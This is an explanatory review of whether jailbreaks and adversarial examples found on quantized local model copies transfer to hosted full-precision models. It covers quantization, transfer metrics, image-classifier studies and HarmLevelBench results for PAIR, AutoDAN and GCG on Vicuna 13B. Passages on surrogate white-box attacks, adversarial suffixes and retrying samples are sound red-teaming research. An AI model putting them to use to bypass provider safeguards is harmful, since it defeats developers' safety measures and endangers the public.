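# Do jailbreaks found on compressed local models work on full-precision hosted models?

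## Compressed copies, hosted models and how transfer is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train a model to predict text from a large corpus, then train it further to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes this later stage as usually consisting of supervised training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model.

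Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that the wording of a prompt can weaken. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-play. Others contain an adversarial suffix, which is text found by an automated search and added to a request to prevent a refusal.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and people who do so at home mostly run a compressed copy, which needs less memory. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, behind the provider's filters and monitoring, and users reach it over the internet. A jailbreak transfers if it works both on the model where someone found it (the source model) and on a second one (the target model). How often jailbreaks transfer from compressed local copies to hosted models determines how far cheap local tests can replace tests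 of the hosted models. It also affects how much a developer risks by publishing weights.

### Why people test on local copies

The most obvious reason to search for jailbreaks on compressed local models is to save money. Models of 9 to 20 billion weights fit on one consumer graphics card after compression, according to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a survey of how people serve mid-size open models. Running a prompt on that card costs little more than the electricity, whereas a provider charges for every token. The saving matters most for automated searches, which may try thousands of variants of one prompt.

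A local copy also exposes the model's internals. Tan and colleagues sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given answer. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. With no-box access, the attacker gets no feedback from the target and must either write prompts without testing them or find them on a surrogate, a source model chosen to stand in for the target. Someone with a local copy has white-box access to that copy, which helps against a hosted model only to the extent that attacks found on the copy transfer.

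The provider of a hosted model can log or block prompts, suspend accounts and retrain the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy on a private machine. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said of open weights in general that developers can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards after release, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Defenders can also use small local models. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, pass each incoming prompt to a tiny model and check its replies for harm before the large model sees the prompt. Their design relies on jailbreaks transferring from the large model to the tiny one.

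### What quantization does to the weights

The most common way to compress a model is quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values but four bits only 16, so going from sixteen bits to four rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Developers also prune models, by removing weights, and distil them, by training a small model on a large one's outputs.

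For example, six weights might share one scale. Four bits can hold the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight, 0.70, is stored as 7, each step is worth 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
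| −0.56 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Each error in this example is at most half a step, or 0.05. With 8 bits, the step would shrink to about 0.0055 and the largest possible error to about 0.003. But the model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results, so the errors can add up too. If all six inputs equal 1, the original weights sum to 0.16 and the restored ones to 0.10. Across billions of weights, most of these errors cancel. The remaining error can still change the next token when two candidates are almost equally probable, as they are when a prompt is on the border between refusal and compliance.

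Each scale has to cover a small group of weights because one large weight makes the rounding step too coarse for the others in its group. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the step would be 1.0 and four of the other five weights would round to zero. The public 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese open-weight models, use groups of 128 weights, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

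The names that appear on downloaded models mix number formats, rounding methods and file types:

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 16-bit floating point with a wide range and coarse steps, the usual format for training and release |
| FP16 | 16-bit floating point with finer steps over a narrower range |
| INT8 | Whole numbers from −128 to 127, multiplied by a shared scale |
| INT4 | The same idea with only 16 whole numbers |
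| AWQ | A method for low-bit weights that uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and shields them from rounding error |
| GPTQ | A method that rounds weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset each error |
| GGUF | A file format for running models on ordinary computers, with levels such as Q8_0 (about 8 bits) and Q4_K_M (between 4 and 5) |

The errors in a compressed copy depend on the rounding method as well as the number of bits. *QuantForge* (2026) describes GPTQ as looking for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise (1/n)‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖², where W holds the original weights and X holds n sample inputs. This keeps the error in the layer's output small, but it may move single weights further than plain rounding would. In the example above, rounding 0.04 up to 0.10 makes that weight less accurate but brings the sum to 0.20, which is closer to 0.16 than the 0.10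 that plain rounding gave. Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore have quite different errors, and a prompt found on one is not guaranteed to work even on the other.

Some low-precision formats also use floating-point numbers. FP8 uses 8 bits and MXFP4 uses 4. Before scaling, MXFP4 values are 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign, so the steps are finest near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Q4_K, used in some GGUF files, groups 256 weights into eight sub-blocks of 32 and gives each sub-block its own scale and offset, according to *QATFactory* (2026).

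A model labelled "4-bit" is rarely 4-bit throughout. The Kimi K2 copy stores only its "routed experts" (sub-networks of which the model uses a few for each token) at 4 bits and leaves the rest of the network at 16. Its publisher, the software company Red Hat, still puts the memory saving at about 75% in *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025). Activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, have their own precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares three versions of a 375-billion-weight model that have identical 4-bit weights but different activation precisions. With 4-bit activations, the average over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points. With 8- or 16-bit activations, the loss disappeared.

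Compression lowers scores most in small models, which are the ones that fit most easily on a laptop. In the same report, the 32-billion-weight model matched or beat its BF16 score at every GGUF level, while the models with 3.7 and 0.9 billion weights lost 6.9 and 5.3 points at Q4_K_M. But average scores are a poor guide to refusals. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* finds that many published accuracy differences are smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise, and an average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

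*HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model's knowledge of later events leaks into decisions dated before them. For the same 27-billion-weight Qwen model, the effect was 5.6 percentage points in the BF16 original, 19.3 at FP8 and 17.2 at 4-bit AWQ. The measured effect therefore did not change steadily as the number of bits fell. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and those for FP8 and BF16 overlap slightly, so the order may be chance.

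### Five differences between a local and a hosted model

A local model can differ from a hosted one in more than precision. Five differences matter, and a study of transfer is easiest to interpret when it varies one at a time.

| Difference | Example | Cases that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The same weights at 4 and at 16 bits | Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020; Vicuna 13B and its 4-bit copies; prompts tried at several precisions |
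| Size | 8 billion and 70 billion weights from one developer | Twenty open models from 0.5 to 70 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) | A public model and a company's private version of it | A public checkpoint and the models derived from it |
| Model family | Llama and GPT, with different developers and training data | Twenty open models; small open models against hosted frontier systems |
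| Filters and monitoring | A bare model and the same model behind a safety classifier | Hosted frontier systems, where most of the other four differ as well |

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a rough idea of how far some of these changes move a model's ordinary output. The paper compares samples of completions from two models given the same prompts, and measures the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the samples is the average similarity within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two. It is near zero if both samples come from the same distribution. The power of a test based on this distance is the share of repeated trials in which it detects a real difference.

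The test had 100% power to detect a swap between models from different families and 75% power to detect a swap between Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Quantization was harder to detect than a swap. The test detected fine-tuning in more than half of trials after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The 13 models compared also clustered by family more than by size. On this evidence, a compressed copy of the target should be a better surrogate than any other company's model, although the evidence comes from continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, which are very different from refusals.

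Filters leave the model's weights unchanged. Cai and colleagues distinguish pre-model guards, which check only the prompt, from post-model guards, which also check the answer. One widely used guard, LlamaGuard 2, caught 71.6% of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks for a 70-billion-weight Llama model when given only the prompts. A provider can also reroute a request. The Chinese developer Kimi (2026) mentions in a footnote to its benchmarks that when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request under its usage policy in Anthropic's coding tool, the request automatically goes to Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider may not know which component produced a refusal or an answer.

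Providers also add hidden text to prompts. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent several models the one-line question "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. The request was billed as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. Either Grok's developer or OpenRouter had placed more than 1,200 tokens in front of the question. A local copy of the same weights would lack that text, and outsiders cannot reproduce it exactly.

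### Hosted models often run at 8 or 4 bits

Hosted open-weight models often run below 16 bits, although the phrase "full-precision served model" assumes that they run at 16. Parikh lists 96 hosted endpoints (one provider's offer of one model) for 13 open models, with the precision that each provider declared in October 2026. Providers declared 8 bits for 39 endpoints, 4 bits for 14 and 16 bits for 12, and gave no precision for the other 31. The count of 12 overstates how many run at full precision, because six of them serve gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published that model with most of its weights already in 4-bit form, and serving them in a 16-bit format adds no detail.

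Large models are expensive to run and users want fast replies, so providers have a motive to cut costs by serving a smaller or quantized variant, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosted open models in late 2025 and argue that customers buy a particular provider's service at a particular time. Hosts of the same named model differ in quantization, safety wrappers and how much text the model can take in.

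Outside audits support this, with some caveats. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints of four Llama models at nine providers. They flagged 11 endpoints, counting only those whose output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights Meta released. The output of one provider's version of the smallest Llama-3 differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's does. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that would change the output.

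Parikh's audit two years later used one-word answers to everyday questions to match 92 of 96 endpoints to their advertised models. However, 22 endpoints differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was actually Google's Gemma 4. Its responses named the model as Gemma, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma's exactly. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release.

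An audit can miss quantization or wrongly flag an honest endpoint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that Gao and colleagues' test, applied to smaller models, caught a switch to 8 bits in fewer than a fifth of trials and often in about 5%, roughly the false-alarm rate. Hidden prompts can also cause false alarms. Parikh cites work in which an added prompt made the same test reject 67% of honest endpoints.

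Some recent models have no 16-bit version to fall short of. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes quantization-aware training, in which the developer rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the loss. DeepSeek rounds its expert weights to MXFP4 in this way throughout post-training, and generates the model's practice answers with real 4-bit weights so that they match what users will get. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, has had 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations since the start of its fine-tuning. The safety training of such a model happens at low precision, and a 4-bit download can contain the very weights that the developer serves. (Few people could run it: 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits take up 1.4 terabytes.)

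A host's declared precision can also mislead. DeepSeek's engineers found that they could convert their 4-bit expert weights to FP8 without loss, so a host that declares 8 bits for this model may be computing with exactly the 4-bit values.

The newsletter collectgarbage, in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, reports that a host offered a 4-bit version of the model GLM-5.2, below its training precision, for four days. The host withdrew it after users complained that its reasoning collapsed, and now serves models only at the precision of their post-training.

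Much less is known about the precision of closed models, whose weights are secret. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, a research manager there wrote "Not quantized. Weights are the same", in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. The comment rules out a change at the time of the price cut but does not show what precision o3 had from the start. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

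"Full precision" is therefore best read as the format in which a developer trained and released a model. This is usually 16 bits for the open models that people compress at home, but a host may run a model in a different format.

### Attack success rate, joint rate and transfer rate

Researchers report transfer in at least three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Suppose someone tries 200 jailbreak prompts on a local source model and on a hosted target. Of these, 100 work on the source, 55 on the target and 40 on both.

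| | Works on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on source | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Fails on source | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. It is 50% on the source (100 of 200) and 27.5% on the target (55 of 200). The joint rate, the share of all prompts that work on both models, is 20% (40 of 200). The transfer rate, the share of prompts that worked on the source that also work on the target, is 40% (40 of 100). It equals the joint rate divided by the source's attack success rate, so a reader can calculate it if a paper reports those two figures.

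Papers do not always use these names. Tan and colleagues call their joint rate the transfer success rate. Cai and colleagues describe their transferability rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer, but their formula divides by all prompts, so it also gives a joint rate. The joint rate equals the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer if a researcher discards every prompt that failed on the source model before counting. Otherwise the joint rate is lower, and it falls further when the source model is hard to jailbreak, even if the prompts that succeed there transfer very well.

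In the bottom row of the table, 15 of the 100 prompts that failed locally worked on the target. A tester who uses the local copy as a filter and discards all local failures would therefore miss 15 of the 55 prompts that worked on the target. Prompts that succeeded locally had a 40% chance of working on the target, compared with 15% for those that failed locally, so local success is useful information but far from a guarantee.

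The measured success rate also depends on how attempts are counted, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Cai and colleagues average over up to 35 replies per prompt, and their rate stays roughly flat as the number of replies grows. But an attacker needs only one harmful reply. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 20 tries would produce at least one 88% of the time.

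### Plain requests and lenient judges

Some requests on a test list get an answer without any jailbreak, so a study needs to send the plain requests to both models as a baseline. Suppose the target in the example answers 20 of the 200 plain requests. Suppose also that 12 of those 20 are among the 40 shared successes, and that the jailbreaks for the other 8 failed on the source. Setting the 20 aside leaves 88 successes on the source and 28 on both models, and the transfer rate drops from 40% to about 32%. The baseline matters most where safety training is weak. OPT-125M, one of the small models that Cai and colleagues test, is a plain text predictor that never had refusal training, so a harmful reply from it does not show that a jailbreak overcame a refusal. Cai and colleagues compare jailbreak prompts with harmless instructions, which suits an attack detector, but measuring transfer would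 require the harmful requests in plain form.

Every figure also depends on the judge, the person or program that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. The simplest judge is a rule that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. It is fast but counts nonsense as a jailbreak. A second language model, trained or instructed to classify answers, can take their content into account. Both Tan et al. and Cai et al. use one. Human judges can check whether an answer would really help someone do harm, but they are slow and disagree about borderline answers.

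Even a slightly lenient judge can noticeably change the measured rates. If the judge in the example wrongly counts one harmless answer in ten as a successful jailbreak, independently on each model, the source's attack success rate rises from 50% to 55%, the target's from 27.5% to about 35%, the joint rate from 20% to 24% and the transfer rate from 40% to 44%, although neither model has become easier to jailbreak. If the judge is lenient only towards the source, the transfer rate falls instead, because the false successes increase the denominator.

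That lopsided case is a real possibility with compressed models, since the smallest ones ramble. Cai and colleagues print a quantized OPT-125M's reply to a request about automating hate speech. The reply is about how often "this thing" would try to kill the writer, and adds that it "would be the largest bot ever!" They present it as an unsafe response and an example of transfer. Its topic is unpleasant, but it contains nothing that anyone could use.

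## Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020: the first tests from compressed to full models

Early tests of transfer from compressed to full-precision models used image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image has pixel changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier choose a wrong label.

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a Cambridge paper that first appeared in 2018, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) considered what happens when a company sells devices that contain a compressed classifier. In one example, an alarm company puts a compressed intruder detector into consumer cameras and bases government products on the same full model. Anyone can buy a camera cheaply and study its network. If adversarial images made on that network also fool the full model, they could help someone defeat the government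 products too.

They compared three directions of attack:

- **Compressed to full:** the attacker makes images on the device's network and tries them on the hidden original.
- **Full to compressed:** the attacker makes images on a public model and tries them on a product that contains a compressed version.
- **Within one compressed model:** the attacker makes and tries the images on the same compressed network.

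The first of these corresponds to testing prompts on a compressed language model at home. "Full precision" meant 32 bits in these experiments, twice the usual figure for language models today.

### Why a change to the pixels can survive compression

A layer of a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results, which gives wᵀx. If an attacker adds a small change η to the input, the sum changes by wᵀη. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If the weights have a typical magnitude of 0.1 and the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 3, although no single pixel changes noticeably. The attacker uses gradients to find the right direction for each value.

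Mild compression preserves the sign and rough size of most large weights, so the same perturbation η should push the compressed and original networks in similar directions. How well this holds depends on how much else compression changes.

Zhao and colleagues used two small networks. LeNet5, with 431,000 weights, classifies handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy. CifarNet, with 1.3 million weights, sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with 85.93% accuracy. The team pruned or quantized each network, then retrained it for at least 300 passes over the data. Two of their three attacks follow the gradient in repeated small steps. The third, DeepFool, searches for a very small change that moves an image across the nearest boundary between two labels.

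They chose attacks that transfer badly, to find a lower limit on transfer. When they trained each architecture twice from different random starting points, without compression, only 7% of DeepFool's images transferred between the two LeNet5 networks and 60% between the two CifarNets. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore did not guarantee transfer.

### Results for pruned and quantized networks

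Moderate pruning barely affected how well adversarial images transferred from the compressed network to the original. Very heavy pruning stopped the transfer but also ruined the network's accuracy on ordinary images. In the other direction, adversarial images made on the original were slightly less effective against networks pruned to about the point where accuracy starts to fall.

The paper is inconsistent about heavy pruning. According to its conclusion, attacks from heavily pruned models work effectively on the original model, but according to its results section, all three attacks fail. In the abstract they published in 2019 and kept in 2020, Zhao and colleagues describe samples at high levels of pruning as "marginally less transferable". The results section is more reliable because it describes the measured curves directly.

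Under quantization, the attacks worked about equally well at every precision above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer weakened somewhat in both directions, but the paper calls the protection marginal. It plots accuracy after each attack without a table, so an exact transfer rate is not available.

They attribute the loss at 4 bits mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format has one bit for the whole-number part and three for the fraction, so large weights and activations are all cut to the same maximum value. An attack made on the clipped network therefore can't use information about which of those weights was originally the largest. Clipping should be less of a problem in 4-bit formats for language models that scale each small group of weights to fit its largest value.

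### Transfer between 32-bit and 1- to 4-bit networks

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) report the numbers that the Cambridge paper lacks. They trained a 32-bit network and versions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, then tested adversarial images made for each network on the others. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the target network still labelled correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. Without an attack, the 32-bit network scored 89%, the 4-bit one 88% and the 1-bit one 79%.

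| Attack | 4-bit network attacked directly | Made on 4-bit, tried on 32-bit | Made on 32-bit, tried on 4-bit | Made on 1-bit, tried on 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 18% | 46% | 40% | 82% |
| BIM (many gradient steps) | 6% | 32% | 26% | 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner (seeks a small change) | 5% | 36% | 32% | 77% |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient from outputs) | 0% | 33% | 23% | 81% |

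(The Carlini-Wagner attack used stronger settings for transfer than for the direct attack.)

Bernhard and colleagues call these results poor transferability, while Zhao and colleagues warn that attacks may be "surprisingly portable". The disagreement is partly about wording. BIM images made on the 4-bit network cut its accuracy by 82 points and the 32-bit network's by 57, about 70% as much. That is a good result for an attacker who cannot see the target. Transfer was slightly weaker from 4-bit to 32-bit than in the opposite direction for all four attacks, on both sets of photographs.

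Adversarial images made on the 1-bit network hardly affected the 32-bit one. The BIM result proves little, because the attack did badly even on the 1-bit network, leaving its accuracy at 66%. The SPSA result is more informative, because the attack cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16% but left the 32-bit network's at 81%.

However, the 1-bit network in the table had 1-bit activations as well as 1-bit weights. Bernhard and colleagues also trained a version with 1-bit weights and 32-bit activations. Its BIM images reduced the 32-bit network's accuracy to 20%, while images from the equivalent network with 4-bit weights reduced it to 31%, so fewer bits per weight did not mean less transfer. They used a different training method for the 1-bit weights than for the others, which may matter more than the number of bits.

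They offer two explanations for the losses. Rounding can map the original and altered values to the same level, which cancels the attack. The gradients of networks at different precisions are also nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities close to zero. But they quantized during training and did not include a second 32-bit network for comparison, so some of the loss could come from training the networks separately. At Cambridge, separate training was enough to block most transfer between the two uncompressed LeNet5 networks.

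### Compressing a finished network or training a compressed one

*Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of compression. It describes an attacker who buys a device, extracts its compressed model and uses it to attack the full-precision model online. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern of pixel changes that fools a classifier on many different images. The closest equivalent for language models is an adversarial suffix that works on many requests.

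Patterns made on networks that were pruned after training, by removing little-used parts of one block and fine-tuning the result, harmed the original network as much as patterns made on the original itself. Patterns made on networks pruned during training were only about half as harmful. Attacks made on networks that Matachana and colleagues quantized to 2, 3 or 4 bits during training also had limited success against the original on CIFAR-10. People who run language models at home usually download a copy whose weights were rounded after training, which is closer to the case of pruning after training.

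Not all the evidence fits this pattern. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) rounded finished networks to 8 and 16 bits for use on microcontrollers, and found that adversarial images made on the 32-bit originals transferred poorly, especially to the 8-bit copies. They also had to round the images to fit the target's input format, which can erase small changes before the network processes them. *TREND* (2020) reports very low transfer for networks whose inputs are rounded to 1 or 2 bits. Input rounding doesn't affect text jailbreaks, because a prompt reaches the compressed and full models as the same tokens.

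An attacker can also exploit the differences between a copy and its original. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers with 8-bit versions that were only about two percentage points less accurate. The two versions of each network still disagreed on 6.3% to 8.1% of images. An ordinary attack on an 8-bit copy usually fooled the original too, but attacks designed to fool only the copy succeeded 92.3% to 97% of the time. A jailbreak found on a compressed model could likewise depend on a quirk of that copy, although an ordinary search isn't designed to find such quirks.

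### Gradient masking

Rounding can also distort the slopes that some attacks use to find adversarial images. Suppose a network rounds an activation to the nearest 0.1. If an attack nudges it from 0.52 to 0.53, the rounded value stays at 0.5 and the measured slope is zero. A nudge from 0.549 to 0.551 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so the slope appears to be 50. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 in both cases. An attack that relies on these slopes fails, although a slightly larger push would still change the activation and perhaps the label. This is called gradient masking, in which adversarial images still exist but the attack can't find them.

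Bernhard and colleagues found that a 4-bit network could resist one attack but remain vulnerable to another. The ZOO attack, which estimates gradients by making tiny changes to an image and comparing the outputs, reduced the 32-bit network to 0% accuracy but left the 4-bit network at 73%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats rounding as a smooth function when it computes gradients, reduced the same 4-bit network to 5%.

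When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO again reduced accuracy to 0% at every precision. The masking came from rounding the activations. GPTQ and AWQ copies of language models usually have low-precision weights and 16-bit activations, so they should mask gradients much less than the fully quantized classifiers did.

Masking can make an attack developed on another model work better than one developed on the target itself. On CIFAR-10, Matachana and colleagues fooled their quantized networks on about 54% to 63% of images with patterns made on those same networks. Patterns made on the full-precision network or on networks pruned after training fooled them on at least 67%. They did not see this effect on images of house numbers. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that a failed gradient attack on a language model running on a phone or other small device can also give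 "a false sense of security". A tester whose search fails on a compressed copy should therefore repeat it on the full-precision weights before concluding that the model is robust.

Larger changes are harder for rounding to remove. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested visible patches, which strongly alter one area of a picture. Patches made on a 32-bit network still succeeded more than 70% of the time on 2-bit networks, including some with different architectures.

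### A 2026 test on 8-bit hardware

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, avoided gradient masking by attacking a surrogate. They sent 50,000 images to the target, a small 8-bit classifier, recorded its labels and trained a 32-bit network to imitate them. The surrogate's labels matched the target's on 82% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images. They made adversarial images on the surrogate and tried them on the target, and also ran the attack against a 32-bit version.

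They report that the images transfer equally well to 8-bit and 32-bit targets, but also that the attack's effectiveness "diminishes" at full precision. Their figures for accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, resolve the contradiction:

| Attack | 8-bit target | 32-bit target |
|---|---|---|
| Through a surrogate, many gradient steps | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Through a surrogate, one gradient step | 35.3 | 33.7 |
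| ZOO, directly on the target | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, directly on the target | 5.2 | 82.2 |

The surrogate attack did almost equally well on both networks. It fell behind the direct attacks on the 32-bit network only because those attacks, whose figures come from Costa and Pinto, were far stronger there. On a second task, detecting whether a person is in the picture, the 8-bit network lost 1.7 points more than the 32-bit one to the one-step attack and 1.7 points less to the many-step attack. These results fit gradient masking, which blocks direct attacks on the 8-bit network but leaves it just as vulnerable to adversarial images made on another network. They do not support Huckelberry and colleagues' conclusion that they exploited a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

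The experiment may not measure transfer from compressed to full models. The paper lists separate surrogates for the 8-bit and 32-bit targets. If each target was tested on images from its own surrogate, the experiment compares two separate attacks.

### From pixels to prompts

An attacker can change an image's pixels in tiny steps that follow the gradient, but can change a prompt only by replacing whole tokens. The attacker can use gradients to find promising replacements, but still has to test them. Every change to a prompt is also large enough for the input format to register. But rounding inside the model can still undo a jailbreak that barely works, as it can with an image that DeepFool has moved just across a boundary. A search that stops at the first success may produce many such prompts.

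Jailbreaks also differ from these attacks in their goal. The transfer experiments on classifiers counted any wrong label as a success, so nine of the ten labels would count on a ten-class network. A jailbreak has to produce one particular kind of answer and sustain it over many tokens. Matachana and colleagues tried to force specific labels, but only on the network where they made each pattern, so they did not measure whether such attacks transfer.

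Finally, labelling is a classifier's main task, whereas refusal is added late in a language model's training. Compression could weaken refusals while barely changing the model's ability to write text. The compressed copy might then answer a harmful request that the original refuses, even without a jailbreak. Accuracy on photographs doesn't measure how often this happens. The classifier results are therefore a reason to expect some jailbreaks to transfer between compressed and full language models, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how many.

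## Vicuna 13B and its 4-bit copies: a direct test in the opposite direction

The closest counterpart to these experiments for language models tests transfer from the full model to compressed copies, while someone testing at home needs to know about transfer in the other direction. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) found jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B v1.5 and tried the same ones on copies compressed with AWQ and GPTQ. Vicuna is an open-weight chat model from 2023, trained on conversations that people shared from ChatGPT. It learned to refuse mostly by imitating those conversations and is easier to jailbreak than most later models. The study does not state how many bits the copies used, but public AWQ and GPTQ copies normally use 4.

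The test set has 56 "How to" questions covering seven topics at eight levels of harm. Belkhiter and colleagues sent each question plainly as a baseline, then with misleading context about the user's ignorance, then inside a role-play story that another language model had written for it. A fourth method, PAP, rewrites the request to make it persuasive, for example by appealing to authority. The prompts don't change from model to model.

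The other three methods tune each prompt to a particular model. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. AutoDAN varies and recombines readable prompts and keeps those most likely to make the target comply. GCG uses the target's gradients to search for an adversarial suffix, which usually looks like gibberish.

The table gives the percentage of the 56 requests for which human judges counted the attack as a success.

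| Prompt | Original | Replayed on AWQ | Replayed on GPTQ | Made directly on AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 44.6 |
| Ignorance context | 30.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| Role play | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| PAP | 80.4 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 67.3 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 85.7 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 71.4 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 66.1 |

Role play's success rate barely changed on the copies, while those of the tuned prompts fell by 28 to 50 percentage points. The study has no results for individual prompts, but the totals limit what the transfer rate could be. Every AutoDAN prompt worked on the original, so its transfer rates to the two copies are 71.4% and 67.9%. With PAIR, 53 prompts worked on the original and 37 on the AWQ copy. At least 34 must have worked on both, so the transfer rate is between 64% and 70%. For GCG on the same copy,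 the range is 38% to 46%.

### Lost transfer or a copy that is harder to attack

A replayed prompt can fail because it doesn't suit the copy or because the copy is harder to attack with any prompt. In the last column of the table, the search ran on the AWQ copy itself, which helps separate these causes.

GCG succeeded on 52 requests on the original. On the copy, it succeeded on 37 when Belkhiter and colleagues ran a new search and on 24 when they replayed the prompts found on the original. The corresponding counts were 53, 48 and 37 for PAIR, and 56, 52 and 40 for AutoDAN. Replaying old prompts instead of running a new search produced 11 fewer successes with PAIR, 12 fewer with AutoDAN and 13 fewer with GCG, which is nearly the same. GCG had the largest overall drop because its search also worked much less well on the copy, with 15 fewer successes than on the original.

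That doesn't necessarily mean the copy was safer. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) notes that the software running its 4-bit copy of another model, Qwen3-4B, cannot compute gradients. Belkhiter and colleagues do not explain how they obtained gradients for the AWQ copy. A poor approximation would have weakened GCG more than PAIR, which needs only the model's replies.

Belkhiter and colleagues' results support the claim that the quantized copies differ from the original, but not their stronger conclusion that quantization generally makes models more robust to transferred attacks. Prompts selected because they succeeded on one model should do worse on almost any other, and the study has no second full-precision model for comparison. Bernhard and colleagues' work on image classifiers has the same limitation.

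In an experiment on text classifiers, compressed models were less robust. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) describes an attack that replaces important words in film reviews with similar ones, chosen with the help of a mid-sized language model, BERT-base. The attack cut the performance of the larger BERT-large by 40% and that of compressed BERT models by more, with the smallest model affected most. Both findings can be right, because these compressed models are smaller networks rather than copies with rounded weights, but compression does not make models more robust in general.

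### Why tuned prompts lose more

Selection alone would produce much of this pattern. Suppose a prompt's strength on the original is s + q, where s is shared by every version of the model and q depends on the exact weights. A search that keeps the strongest prompts will favour those with high q as well as high s. The value of q changes on a copy with slightly different weights.

If s and q are independent and normally distributed, and q on the copy is unrelated to q on the original, then the expected share of a selected prompt's advantage that survives is

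Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(q)).

If quirks of Vicuna's exact weights account for 30% of the variation between candidate prompts, and a copy shares none of those quirks, a prompt selected for its success on Vicuna keeps 70% of its advantage on the copy. A real copy keeps some of the quirks, so the loss should be smaller than 30%. A role-play story that nobody selected this way has no such advantage to lose.

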